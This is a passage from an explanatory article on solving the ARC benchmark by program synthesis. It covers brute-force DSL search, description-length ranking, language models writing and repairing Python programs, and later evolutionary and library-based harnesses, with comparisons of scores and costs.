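Wind stopped at four functions because the number of possible programs grows quickly with length. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are 100^4, or 100 million, chains of four. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a million per second.

| Operations in the chain | Possible programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 0.01 seconds |
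| 3 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 4 | 100 million | under 2 minutes |
| 5 | 10 billion | almost 3 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | about 12 days |
| 8 | 10 quadrillion | over 300 years |

These figures are for a simple language in which each operation takes a single grid. In a language like Hodel's, a function may also need a colour, an object or another function as input, so each step has many more possibilities.

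Search time depends more on the length of the program than on the number of operations in the language. For programs that chain four operations from a set of 100, doubling the set to 200 makes the search 16 times as long, while doubling the length to eight makes it 100 million times as long. Neumann and Pintér's *Solving ARC with non-procedural program induction* also identifies this exponential growth with program length as the main drawback of existing solvers.

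A search could avoid most of this work if it could detect early progress towards a solution. Ferré explains that this is difficult on ARC because a useful intermediate grid may differ from the final output in size, colours and shapes, so comparing the two can be misleading. Most operations also can't be reversed, so the search can't work backwards from the answer. As a result, the solver usually has to complete a program before it can tell whether any of it was useful.

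Even so, brute-force search could solve more tasks than the 2020 result suggests. A single search entry later solved 40% of the private tasks, and the 2020 entries together solved 49%. Since no 2020 entry scored above 21% alone, the entrants must have solved rather different sets of tasks, presumably because they had chosen different operations. Knoop and Chollet concluded that plain brute-force search could solve at least half of ARC-AGI-1. This later led to doubts about how much those tasks had measured.

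### Choosing programs by description length

When several programs reproduce the demonstration pairs, a solver needs another way to choose among them. A common one is the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data is the one that compresses it the most. The total length is the length of the model plus the length of any extra information needed to recover the data from the model.

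The invented task has three output grids of nine cells each. Each cell takes about 3.3 bits to write down, because there are ten colours, so listing all three outputs takes about 90 bits. A program that stored the outputs would pass the check, but it would be at least that long. If the rule "fill the row" takes 20 bits and reproduces the outputs exactly from the inputs, it saves about 70 bits, so the principle favours the rule over the stored outputs.

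Compression is good at rejecting programs that memorize, but it is less helpful for choosing between "fill the row with the cell's colour" and "fill the row with colour 2". Both are short, and which one is shorter depends on how the language encodes colours and references to cells. Compression alone therefore cannot remove the risk that Chollet warned about.

Ferré built the solver MADIL around description length, which he uses to guide the search and to rank finished programs. In one of his examples, coloured lines divide the input into four quarters, and the top-left quarter contains a shape. The output shows the shape in the colour of the lines, mirrored to the right and downwards to form a symmetrical picture.

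A conventional solver would need to chain four steps: crop the top-left quarter, recolour the shape, mirror it to the right and mirror it down. After the crop, the solver would have little evidence of progress.

MADIL instead breaks both grids into parts. It can describe the input as "four quarters separated by red lines, three of them empty" and the output as "a small picture and its mirror images", which are both much shorter than a list of cells. Each step shortens the description, so MADIL can measure its progress before it has a complete program. It then searches for connections between the parts and finds that the output has the colour of the input's lines and the outline of the input's shape.

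This lets MADIL follow a few promising paths deeply instead of trying every short program. It can find complex solutions in under a minute on one processor, and it finds most of them along the first path it tries. But it solved only 2% of the tasks at ARCathon 2022 and 7% at ARC Prize 2024, well below Wind's program from 2020. Even a better search is limited to the patterns and functions the developer supplied, and Ferré's still covered only a small part of ARC.

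### A purely symbolic solver in 2026

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, the most informative recent test of this approach. Case and Danger wanted to see how far a solver could get without a neural network. Like MADIL, AlexNot looks for programs that compress the task well, but it searches by evolution, repeatedly altering candidates and keeping the better ones. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers based on the Core Knowledge priors to guide what it tries.

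AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is harder than the test Wind faced because its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. AlexNot used 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. The winning Kaggle entry of 2025 cost more than 5,000 times as much.

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025, but the comparison favors AlexNot because its score comes from public tasks. AlexNot is very cheap to run, but it scores far below the best Kaggle entries of 2026.

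Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They do not recommend going back to purely symbolic AI. Most later work on program synthesis for ARC also used neural networks, often by having a language model write the programs.

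## How does a language model solve ARC by writing Python programs?

Brute-force search has to try programs in bulk because it has no measure of which ones are plausible. Given a task's demonstration pairs, a language model trained on large amounts of code can write a program that is much more likely to fit them. Most of its attempts are still wrong, but a computer can quickly run each one on the demonstration inputs and discard the failures.

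### The procedure

Solvers of this kind differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. Write out the task's grids as text, images or both.
2. Ask the model to reason about the rule and then write a Python function that turns an input grid into an output grid.
3. Repeat the request many times to collect many different functions.
4. Run every function on the demonstration inputs.
5. Score each function by how closely its outputs match the correct ones.
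6. Show the model some of the best failures, along with what they got wrong, and ask for repairs. Run and score the repaired functions too.
7. Run the functions that fit every demonstration on the test input, and count how many of them produce each output grid.
8. Submit the two most common grids.

Step 3 works because a language model generates each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can produce a different program each time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model would write nearly the same program every time.

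In step 5, a function fits only if it gets every cell of every demonstration output right. The solver also needs to rank the functions that don't fit, so that it can choose which ones to repair. It can rank them by the share of demonstration pairs they get right, or the share of cells, even though ARC's own scoring is all-or-nothing.

### Programs that fit but are wrong

Here are two Python functions that a model might write for the invented row-filling task. They differ only in how they choose the colour.

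```python
def own_colour(grid):
    output = []
    for row in grid:
        colour = max(row)                   # the cell's colour, or 0
        output.append([colour] * len(row))
    return output

def always_2(grid):
    output = []
    for row in grid:
        colour = 2 if max(row) > 0 else 0   # colour 2, or 0
        output.append([colour] * len(row))
    return output
```

Both functions pass all three demonstrations, but `always_2` gives the wrong colour on the test input, so it is a spurious program.

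Now suppose the task's designer had used colour 7 in the third demonstration:

```
                  input       output

demonstration 3   0 0 0       0 0 0
                  0 0 0       0 0 0
                  0 0 7       7 7 7
```

`always_2` would fill the bottom row with 2s and fail the check, so the solver would discard it before running it on the test input. `own_colour` would still pass. In a row with two colours, it would pick the one with the higher number, an untested assumption that does no harm here because no row in the task has two colours.

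Spurious programs, which fit every demonstration but fail the test, seem to be fairly uncommon on real ARC tasks. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) found one for only one of 100 tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) sampled far more programs per task from a smaller model they had trained for the purpose. Their paper, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, reports that about 9% of the programs that fit the demonstrations were wrong on the test.

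Voting on the test output removes some of these programs. Many different programs can implement the intended rule, and they all produce the same test output, whereas programs with unrelated mistakes tend to produce different outputs. Li and colleagues estimated that a simple majority vote would remove about half of their spurious programs.

A vote doesn't help when the model tends strongly to write programs that use the wrong rule. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a task where an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit every demonstration. Four of the solver's five programs used the arithmetic rule, which was wrong.

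The second submission can still solve such a task, but only if its grid differs from the first. Moghe and Chin therefore merge all programs that produce the same test output before choosing what to submit. In this case, merging leaves two candidates, so the solver submits both and gets the task right.

Sometimes no program fits all the demonstrations, and the solver has to guess using programs that fit only some of them. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) gives each candidate grid a weight equal to the number of programs that produced it, plus 1,000 times the average share of demonstrations those programs got right. For example, a grid from ten programs that fit every demonstration gets a weight of 1,010, while a grid from 300 programs that fit half of them gets 800.

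A system that writes a correct program can still fail the task if it chooses another program's wrong answer. Pourcel and colleagues found that voting scored an average of 9.5 percentage points less than a perfect selector, which would always pick the correct grid if any program had produced it. Moghe and Chin lost much less, recovering about 95% of the tasks for which at least one program was right, but they had only five final programs per task to choose from, while Pourcel and colleagues had 6,000.

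### Stating the rule in words first

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model would write better programs if it first described the rule in plain English. They tested GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, on 100 of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, allowing it one attempt at each test input.

In the full version of Wang and colleagues' method, GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules for each task and then summarized them as eight. It wrote eight Python programs for each of these rules, and had up to three rounds to repair the programs using their results on the demonstrations. They compared this method with simpler versions and with versions that had human help.

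| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the output grid directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without stating rules first | 23% |
| GPT-4 states rules, summarizes them and writes programs | 30% |
| A person picks the correct rule from GPT-4's 64, if there is one | 33% |
| A person writes the rule and GPT-4 writes the programs | 45% |

Much of the jump from 23% to 30% probably came from the repairs rather than from stating rules in words. Wang and colleagues mention no repair rounds for the version that went straight to code. Without repairs, the version that stated rules first scored 24%, just one task better. Stating a rule first helped more clearly in a separate test on puzzles about lists of numbers, where it raised the score from 59% to 69%.

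GPT-4 benefits more clearly from a correct description of the rule. With rules written by people, it solved 38% of the tasks before any repairs. When it suggested its own rules, 64 per task, they included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 tasks, and it turned 33 of those into working programs. It failed more often at finding the rule than at coding it.

Some failures occurred because the description didn't suit the model writing the program. One person's rule referred to a "color pattern on the left side", which GPT-4 wrongly took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own description of the same task mentioned a 3x3 coloured square, and it could turn that description into a correct program.

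Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 state the rule and then write the output grid itself, without a program, and it solved 19% of the tasks. Giving it human-written rules instead made no difference, but it solved 45% when asked to turn those rules into Python programs. GPT-4 could often translate a rule it was given into code, but it was bad at applying the rule cell by cell, which a Python interpreter does without error.

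Even so, the method was not yet the best way to solve ARC. Wind's brute-force program from 2020 solved 43% of the same 100 tasks without a language model.

### Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o

Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (June 2024) showed how far the approach could go with many more programs. The work took him about six days, much of which he spent on the prompts.

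GPT-4o accepts images, but Greenblatt found its vision "terrible on grids". It could not reliably read the colours in an image larger than 12x12 cells, and was quite bad even at 8x8. He therefore gave it each grid as an image and in several text forms:

- The whole grid, with a spreadsheet-style label such as B3 for each cell.
- The cells of each colour, grouped into connected shapes.
- The same shapes moved to the top-left corner, so that the model could compare them regardless of position.
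- For some prompts, a list of the cells that changed between input and output.

The prompt also contained several tasks that Greenblatt had worked through by hand, with detailed reasoning followed by code. He wrote separate prompts for tasks where the grid changes size and tasks where it doesn't, and used the fuller set of text forms only when the size stays the same. A complete prompt had about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

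GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task. Greenblatt's software then picked 12 failed programs to repair, mainly favoring those with the fewest wrong cells, while avoiding programs whose outputs were too similar. GPT-4o received each program's actual output and the correct output and tried to fix the code. It made 384 attempts to repair the most promising program, 288 for the next, and progressively fewer for the rest, for a total of about 3,000. The software skipped this stage for tasks that already had at least 32 programs fitting the demonstrations.

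It chose the final answers by majority vote. It also rejected any answer identical to the test input, because no ARC task has such an answer and programs that return their input unchanged can appear nearly correct.

Greenblatt measured what each part added on 100 tasks from the public evaluation set:

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with images and simple text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
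| Separate prompts by grid size, with more detailed text grids | 1,024 | 27% |
| As above, plus a list of changed cells and different worked examples | 1,024 | 30% |
| Same prompt, twice as many programs | 2,048 | 34% |
| Programs from all prompts combined, including one minor variant | 5,120 | 37% |
| The same programs plus repairs | 8,160 | 50% |

Repairs made the largest difference, and they helped more than Greenblatt expected. They solved about a fifth of the tasks that were still unsolved. He estimated that without repairs, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 new programs to reach 50%, and the basic prompt 1.5 million. Repairs probably helped so much because GPT-4o often made small coding mistakes, such as being off by one cell, which it could fix without having to find the correct idea again.

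Repairs helped much more in one later study than in another. Pourcel and colleagues compared 6,000 new programs per task with 3,000 new programs and 3,000 repairs. Repairs raised the score from about 20% to 26% for Mistral Large 2, and from 6% to 14% for a much smaller Qwen model. But Moghe and Chin gained less than one point from repairs with DeepSeek V3.2. They allowed each program only one round of repair, and thought their selection method might already have provided most of the benefit.

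Greenblatt's scores depended heavily on the set of tasks:

| Task set | Three submissions | Two submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 public training tasks | 72% | 70% |
| 100 public evaluation tasks | 50% | 48% |

Greenblatt had not used these tasks to adjust his prompts, though he had used others from the same sets. With only 100 tasks from each set, he estimated the standard error at about five percentage points. A crowdsourced study had found that people averaged 85% on the training tasks. He knew of no such figure for the harder evaluation tasks and guessed that it might be about 70%.

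Commenters soon disputed the "SoTA" (state of the art) in the post's title. Greenblatt had compared his 50% on public tasks with an earlier system's 34% on private tasks, but the two systems had scored about the same on the public tasks. He agreed that the comparison was misleading and edited the post.

ARC Prize's later test was more favourable to him. A version with 2,048 programs per task scored 43% on the semi-private tasks, which was as good as its score on the public ones. GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks during training, so the match was also evidence that it had not simply memorized their answers.

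Moghe and Chin put the method's cost at roughly $400 per task, and Greenblatt said he used over 1,000 times as much computing power per task as earlier work.

### How much do more programs help?

If each program has a small chance *p* of being correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* programs is correct is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^N
```

Suppose *p* is 0.1%. With 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 - 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 programs, it is over 99%. The solver can therefore solve a task almost every time even if nearly all the model's programs are wrong, provided it can recognize a correct one.

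Greenblatt's 5,000 programs solved 37% of tasks before repairs, but by this calculation they should have solved nearly all of them. They fell short because tasks vary enormously in difficulty. The table shows the results for five equally large groups of tasks, each ten times as hard as the one before.

| Chance that one program is correct | 100 programs | 1,000 programs | 10,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
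| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **All tasks** | **35%** | **55%** | **75%** |

Going from 100 programs to 1,000 adds 20 points, but adding another 20 takes 9,000 more programs. The extra programs mainly help with tasks of medium difficulty, because the solver has already solved the easy tasks and still has too few programs to solve the hardest ones.

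Greenblatt's results followed this pattern. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, or about ten points for every tenfold increase. That is the expected gain if about a tenth of the tasks fall into each tenfold band of difficulty.

Knoop and Chollet extended this trend and concluded that beating ARC-AGI-1, for which the prize target was 85%, would take more than 100 million programs per task. As a rough check, if each doubling of the number of programs adds three percentage points, going from 43% to 85% takes 14 doublings, which brings 2,048 programs to about 34 million. A slightly slower rate of improvement would bring the total to 100 million.

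Nobody has shown that the trend would continue that far. ARC Prize argued in its report on OpenAI's o1 model that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as correct answers can be identified by an external check. But on ARC, programs can be checked only against the demonstrations, so a larger search also finds more programs that fit the demonstrations and still get the test wrong.

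A given model may also be practically unable to solve some tasks. Moghe and Chin found that, on a given task, either most or all of their programs tended to succeed or none did. Pourcel and colleagues found that a small Qwen model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per task. Greenblatt expected his trend to break down within ten more doublings.

The estimate of 100 million also applied only to GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method. A better model or prompt raises *p* and can greatly reduce the number of programs needed. In 2026, Moghe and Chin solved 57.5% of the public evaluation tasks with five final programs per task, at a cost of $0.25. Their model may have seen those tasks in training, but it solved only 15.5% when it had to predict the grid in a single step. Much of the later work on program synthesis used evolutionary methods and agents that revise their own ideas to improve the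 model's attempts instead of adding more of them.

### Why Python replaced hand-made languages

Brute-force search needed a hand-made DSL to restrict the programs it tried, but a language model needs this restriction less because it rarely writes random code.

Models are also much better at writing Python than a newly invented language, because their training data contains huge amounts of Python, including code that uses NumPy, a popular library for working with arrays of numbers. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often used NumPy's ready-made functions to transform the grids. By contrast, Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that language models often fail to write fully correct programs in unfamiliar DSLs.

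The other advantage of Python is that it can cover a wider range of tasks. Li and colleagues allowed any Python code partly because a hand-made DSL might miss many of the unusual ones.

Wang and colleagues also used nearly the same method outside ARC. On 89 text-editing problems like those that FlashFill solves, GPT-4 wrote Python programs that fit all the examples for 94% of them, compared with 75% for CrossBeam, a system that searched for programs in a specialized language. The problems had no separate test examples, so these figures don't show how many of the programs were spurious.

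Some ARC rules are still awkward to express in Python. Wang and colleagues describe a task that involves finding an irregular shape and filling it in an irregular pattern. GPT-4 had the correct rule but could not write the program, which they thought would be difficult even for a person to write.

Some developers still supply hand-made operations. Li and colleagues gave their model a Python library of functions for common jobs such as extracting objects and detecting symmetry. The model could use these functions like those of a DSL, or write ordinary Python when none of them suited the task.

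### Is this reasoning or search?

Greenblatt's result started an argument about who or what had solved the tasks. One reader on Redwood Research's blog called 5,000 programs per task "less reasoning and more luck" and wanted to see a good score with fewer than 500. Greenblatt replied that an updated version scored 36% with about 256 programs per task, but the reader was only slightly more convinced.

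Knoop and Chollet also regarded the method as brute-force search. They pointed out that accuracy rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, which is typical of brute force. They added that a person solving an ARC task thinks of a couple of possible rules and checks them, rather than testing millions of programs.

The comparison with people is a fair criticism of the method's efficiency. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence, because any solver that makes repeated attempts at tasks of widely varying difficulty can produce a similar curve, whether its attempts are thoughtful or nearly random.

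Greenblatt's main reply was that random Python programs would solve practically nothing, even with 6,000 tries, so the programs GPT-4o wrote must already have been close to the right answer. A simple calculation supports him. Picking one program out of 8,000 takes about 13 bits of information, or 13 yes-or-no answers, while even a short function like `own_colour` takes hundreds of bits to write out as text. The check on the demonstrations therefore supplied only a small part of the information needed to specify the program. The repair stage supplied more by showing GPT-4o its errors, and the rest came from the model and the prompt.

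He turned this into an argument against Chollet, who had said that language models don't learn anything while they are answering a question. According to Greenblatt, the following three claims can't all be true:

- Reaching about 50% on the evaluation tasks requires at least a little learning about each new task.
- Choosing among several thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are answering a question.

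Greenblatt accepted the first two and rejected the third. He thought GPT-4o learned something about each task from the demonstrations in its prompt, although much less efficiently than a person would.

One could instead use Chollet's account of language models to reject the first claim. He and Knoop describe a model as a store of memorized programs, which it retrieves and combines to suit the prompt. If familiar pieces of code are enough for half the tasks, a solver could reach 50% by retrieving many combinations and checking them, without learning anything new. Greenblatt's score is consistent with either explanation, because it shows only that the model produced useful programs, not how it produced them.

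The number of programs GPT-4o needed to write doesn't depend only on how well it reasons. The model often misread the grids and made simple coding mistakes, so it needed many attempts even when it had the right idea. Greenblatt compared his text versions of the grids to tools that help a blind person with a visual puzzle.

Another reader thought it odd to credit GPT-4o with intelligence when Greenblatt had designed a system that made the problem easier. Greenblatt answered that he and the model each deserved some credit, since the method would have done much worse without his careful prompts and would not have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. His role matters for Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalization because, although he wrote no rules for individual tasks, he studied the format, built representations to suit it and chose worked examples that taught the model how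 to approach such puzzles.

In remarks that a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, Chollet called the method program synthesis and said that a neural network was the best way to deal with the combinatorial explosion. The network guesses which region of program space is promising, and an exact search then tests the candidates there. He called this combination "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to a system that follows explicit rules, in this case a Python interpreter.

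Greenblatt objected that if any language model with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic, then it isn't very interesting to say that ARC requires neurosymbolic methods. A reader replied that the claim could still be false if a language model scored highly by returning the output grids directly. Reasoning models have since done so on ARC Prize's leaderboard, where by default they can't run code.

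## How was program search made more efficient?

Greenblatt's system wrote about 5,000 programs for each task before using any feedback on their mistakes, then made one round of repairs. Later systems started with fewer programs and revised them over several rounds, a cycle that Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. In each round, a model proposes candidate solutions, the system checks them against the demonstration pairs, and the model uses the errors to guide its next attempt.

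The number of candidates per task fell from Greenblatt's 8,000 to 500 in late 2024, and to between 10 and 40 in 2025. Better loops account for part of this drop, but language models were also improving, and few published results separate the two effects.

### Evolving Python functions

In December 2024, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, about ten points more than Greenblatt. Berman's *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024) describes a method inspired by biological evolution:

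1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a first generation of Python functions.
2. The software runs each function on the demonstration inputs. It ranks the functions by how many demonstrations they get completely right, and then by how many cells they get right in the others.
3. Sonnet writes several revised versions of each of the best functions.
4. The software tests the revisions and picks the best ones for the next generation. It stops when a function reproduces every demonstration, or after four generations.
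5. The two best functions from all generations produce the two submissions.

Keeping only the top-ranked functions can discard a useful idea. In Berman's example, a task has three demonstrations, and 30 functions solve the first two while only one solves the third. The ten best functions would then all fail on the third demonstration. To avoid this, he ran a second track that put several functions into one prompt, including at least one that solved each demonstration, and asked Sonnet to combine them. These prompts were long, which made them expensive and harder for the model to use well, so he kept the simpler track too.

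Berman compared a single generation of 200 functions per task with four generations of 50 on 60 training tasks. The single generation solved 42 tasks and the four generations solved 45, a difference that could easily be chance. However, 19 of the 45 solutions came from the later generations, often because a revision fixed a function whose output had only one or two wrong cells.

The method was also much cheaper than Greenblatt's. One later estimate put the cost at $29 per task, assuming every task used all 500 functions. The true average must have been lower, since the search stopped early on easy tasks and the contest allowed at most $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 each.

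### Rules in English

In September 2025, Berman used nearly the same algorithm as before, but now evolved plain-English instructions. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025) reports scores of 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the previous best was 25%.

The new system used Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI. Grok-4 first wrote 30 sets of instructions for a task. If none worked on all the demonstrations, it revised each of the best five separately. If that failed too, it wrote five more by combining the best ones so far, for a maximum of 40 sets.

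Python can't run English instructions, so Berman had other copies of Grok-4 follow them on each demonstration input. The software then compared the resulting grids with the correct ones. This check is slower than running a program. It is also less reliable, because a wrong grid may result from wrong instructions or from the model's mistakes in following them.

Berman accepted this because he thought the rules in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complex to write neatly in Python. The rules depend on context and on recognizing subtle patterns, and he expected programs for them to be "unwieldy" and "brittle". For example, a program needs a definition of a pattern before it can "complete the pattern", while a person can follow that instruction without one.

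Berman's higher scores don't show that English works better, since he had also switched to a much stronger model. Grok-4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 without any loop, well above his first system's score.

### A library that carries over between tasks

Berman's systems started each task from scratch, even if they had just solved a similar one. Eric Pang wanted a solver that could reuse what it learned in one puzzle, such as the idea of gravity, in the next. His write-up in ctpang's *arc_agi* (2025) describes combining Berman's approach with DreamCoder, a program synthesis system from 2020.

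DreamCoder alternates between solving tasks and improving its library of functions. It first tries to solve tasks by combining functions from the library, using a neural network to suggest which combinations to try. It then looks for pieces of code that several solutions share, and adds a piece to the library as a new function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter overall. Finally, it trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on new ones made by running programs from the library. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried DreamCoder on ARC with 77 hand-made operations, but it solved only 4.5% of the public evaluation tasks.

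Pang replaced the hand-made operations with Python and the small network with Grok-4. His library starts empty and stores whole programs instead of shared pieces. For each new task, the system does the following:

1. It runs every program in the library on the demonstration inputs and scores the results.
2. It picks two programs at random, favouring those with higher scores.
3. It shows Grok-4 the task, the two programs and the differences between their outputs and the correct ones.
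4. It tests the programs that Grok-4 writes in response and adds the best one to the library.

Pang ran the system once through the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2, which filled the library with 538 programs. He then ran it twice through the semi-private tasks, generating five new programs per task each time. Solving a task therefore took ten calls to Grok-4. Filling the library had already taken 1,000 calls, as many as solving 100 tasks.

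The table compares Pang's and Berman's systems with Grok-4 alone. Some of the costs come from Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), which lists leaderboard results.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 alone | 66.7% at $1.01 per task | 16.0% at $2.17 per task |
| Pang: Python with a library | 77.1% at $2.56 per task | 26.0% at $3.97 per task |
| Berman: English instructions | 79.6% at $8.42 per task | 29.4% |

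Pang's system added about ten points to Grok-4's score on both versions for roughly twice the price. This gain came from the library, the repeated attempts and the check on the demonstrations combined, so the library's contribution could be much smaller. Pang also warned against comparing his ten calls directly with Berman's 500 and Greenblatt's 8,000, because Berman and Greenblatt had used older models.

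Berman's English instructions did slightly better than Pang's Python programs, but the difference on ARC-AGI-2 was only about four tasks out of 120. The AI company Imbue compared the two approaches more directly by trying both in the same system. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that evolving only English rules brought no significant improvement and cost far more. Imbue instead had the model explain the rule in English before writing the Python code. Its best version scored 95.1% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, so by 2026 models could write Python programs for most of the rules that had worried Berman.

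### Training a model on its own attempts

None of these loops changed the language model itself. SOAR, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, alternates between searching for solutions and training the model on the programs it wrote during the search.

Half of the search's 6,000 attempts per task are repairs. The software is more likely to repair programs that get more of the demonstrations right, but it also repairs some that it has tried less often. A repaired program can be repaired again.

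The obvious training data is the programs that solved their tasks, but most tasks have none. Pourcel and colleagues therefore also used the failures. A program that gives the wrong outputs for one task is a correct solution to another task, the one whose outputs are whatever the program produced. Suppose a model tries the invented row-filling task and writes a program that fills the column instead:

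```
                  input       correct     program's
                              output      output

demonstration 1   0 0 0       0 0 0       2 0 0
                  2 0 0       2 2 2       2 0 0
                  0 0 0       0 0 0       2 0 0
```

SOAR can replace the correct outputs with the program's outputs, which turns the failure into a solved example of a column-filling task. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. It makes every attempt a possible training example, which gave 2.4 million for the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. To save computing power, Pourcel and colleagues used at most 50 per task, half from the most accurate programs and half from the least accurate.

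The relabelled failures helped only a little. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters solved 29.3% of the training tasks with 3,000 new programs per task. Training it only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%, and training it on the relabelled mixture instead raised it to 36.5%. Relabelling programs chosen at random gave 32.4%, less than training on correct programs alone.

After four rounds on the training tasks, the models had two more rounds on the public evaluation tasks. SOAR didn't have the answers to these, so it chose programs by their accuracy on the demonstrations. This form of test-time training added about three to five points. The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation tasks that each model solved.

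| Model | One program | 6,000 attempts, no training | 6,000 attempts after SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 1.8% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| All five combined | | | 52.0% |

SOAR solved 208 of the 400 tasks, a score of 52%. Pourcel and colleagues reached this score by pooling the programs of all five models and voting on the answers, which meant 30,000 attempts per task. No single model scored as high, and each model's own gain was between 19 and 23 percentage points. ARC Prize (2025) says that SOAR raised performance "up to 52%", while Chollet and colleagues write that it improved performance "by up to 52%", which describes the score as a gain.

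The smaller models also learned a lot from the larger ones. When the 7B model trained only on its own programs, it solved 19.9% of the evaluation tasks. Training on programs from all five models raised that to 33.0% before the last two rounds, so only part of its improvement came from its own programs.

SOAR makes better use of its attempts, but it still needs 6,000 per task in every round. It also seems hard to extend to ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes a three-month effort that ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, or two out of 120.

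### Loops around commercial models

Developers can't easily retrain a commercial model, but they can change its harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and controls how often it is called. In late 2025, the startup Poetiq showed how much a harness could improve results on ARC-AGI-2. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes Poetiq's harness as a loop in which the model generates a solution, criticizes it, refines it and verifies the result. The solutions are programs, and the harness selects its final answers based on agreement among them.

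ARC Prize tested Poetiq's harness with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and created a new leaderboard category for such systems. The harness raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but also the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. That comes to about $130 extra for each additional task solved. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task.

A better model soon made the same approach cheaper and more accurate. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, after some changes to its prompts and code. That score is from the public tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54%.

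Imbue designed its February 2026 system with more attention to spurious programs. The system starts each task with a program that returns its input unchanged, then asks a model to improve it. Some prompts ask for small corrections and others for a completely different interpretation of the puzzle, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. A quarter of the time, the system gives the model three earlier programs to combine. It discards any revision that produces the same outputs as before, and stops after 16 rounds or once it has two programs with high enough scores.

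Accuracy on the demonstrations makes up 90% of a program's score. Another 7% comes from a reasoning model's judgement of whether the program would work on the test inputs. The last 3% is for simplicity, with points lost for length and for fixed numbers and colours. In the invented row-filling task, `always_2` and `own_colour` both get full marks for accuracy, but `always_2` would lose simplicity points for containing the colour 2 and judgement points because the test input has a 5.

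This matters particularly for ARC-AGI-2, whose test inputs often differ from the demonstrations in unexpected ways. In one task that Imbue describes, every demonstration has a red dividing line with a pattern on its left. One test input has a yellow line that reaches only partway across the grid, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line would reproduce all the demonstrations but fail on these test inputs.

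Imbue ran the same prompts with three models on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | Alone | With evolution | Cost with evolution | Share of failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 per task | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 per task | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 per task | 59% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the fewest points because it had little room to improve, but the loop fixed more than half of the tasks the model had failed. Stronger models may be better at using feedback, or their failures may have been closer to correct. Imbue submitted its system for testing on the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize wasn't evaluating new community submissions at the time. The startup Confluence Labs reported a higher public score that month, 97.9% at $11.77 per task, also with programs written by language models.

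ARC Prize predicted in 2025 that AI companies would eventually build such improvements into their own models. Whether or not they did so, the advantage of a separate harness has shrunk. ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists several models above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

### Getting more from a cheap model

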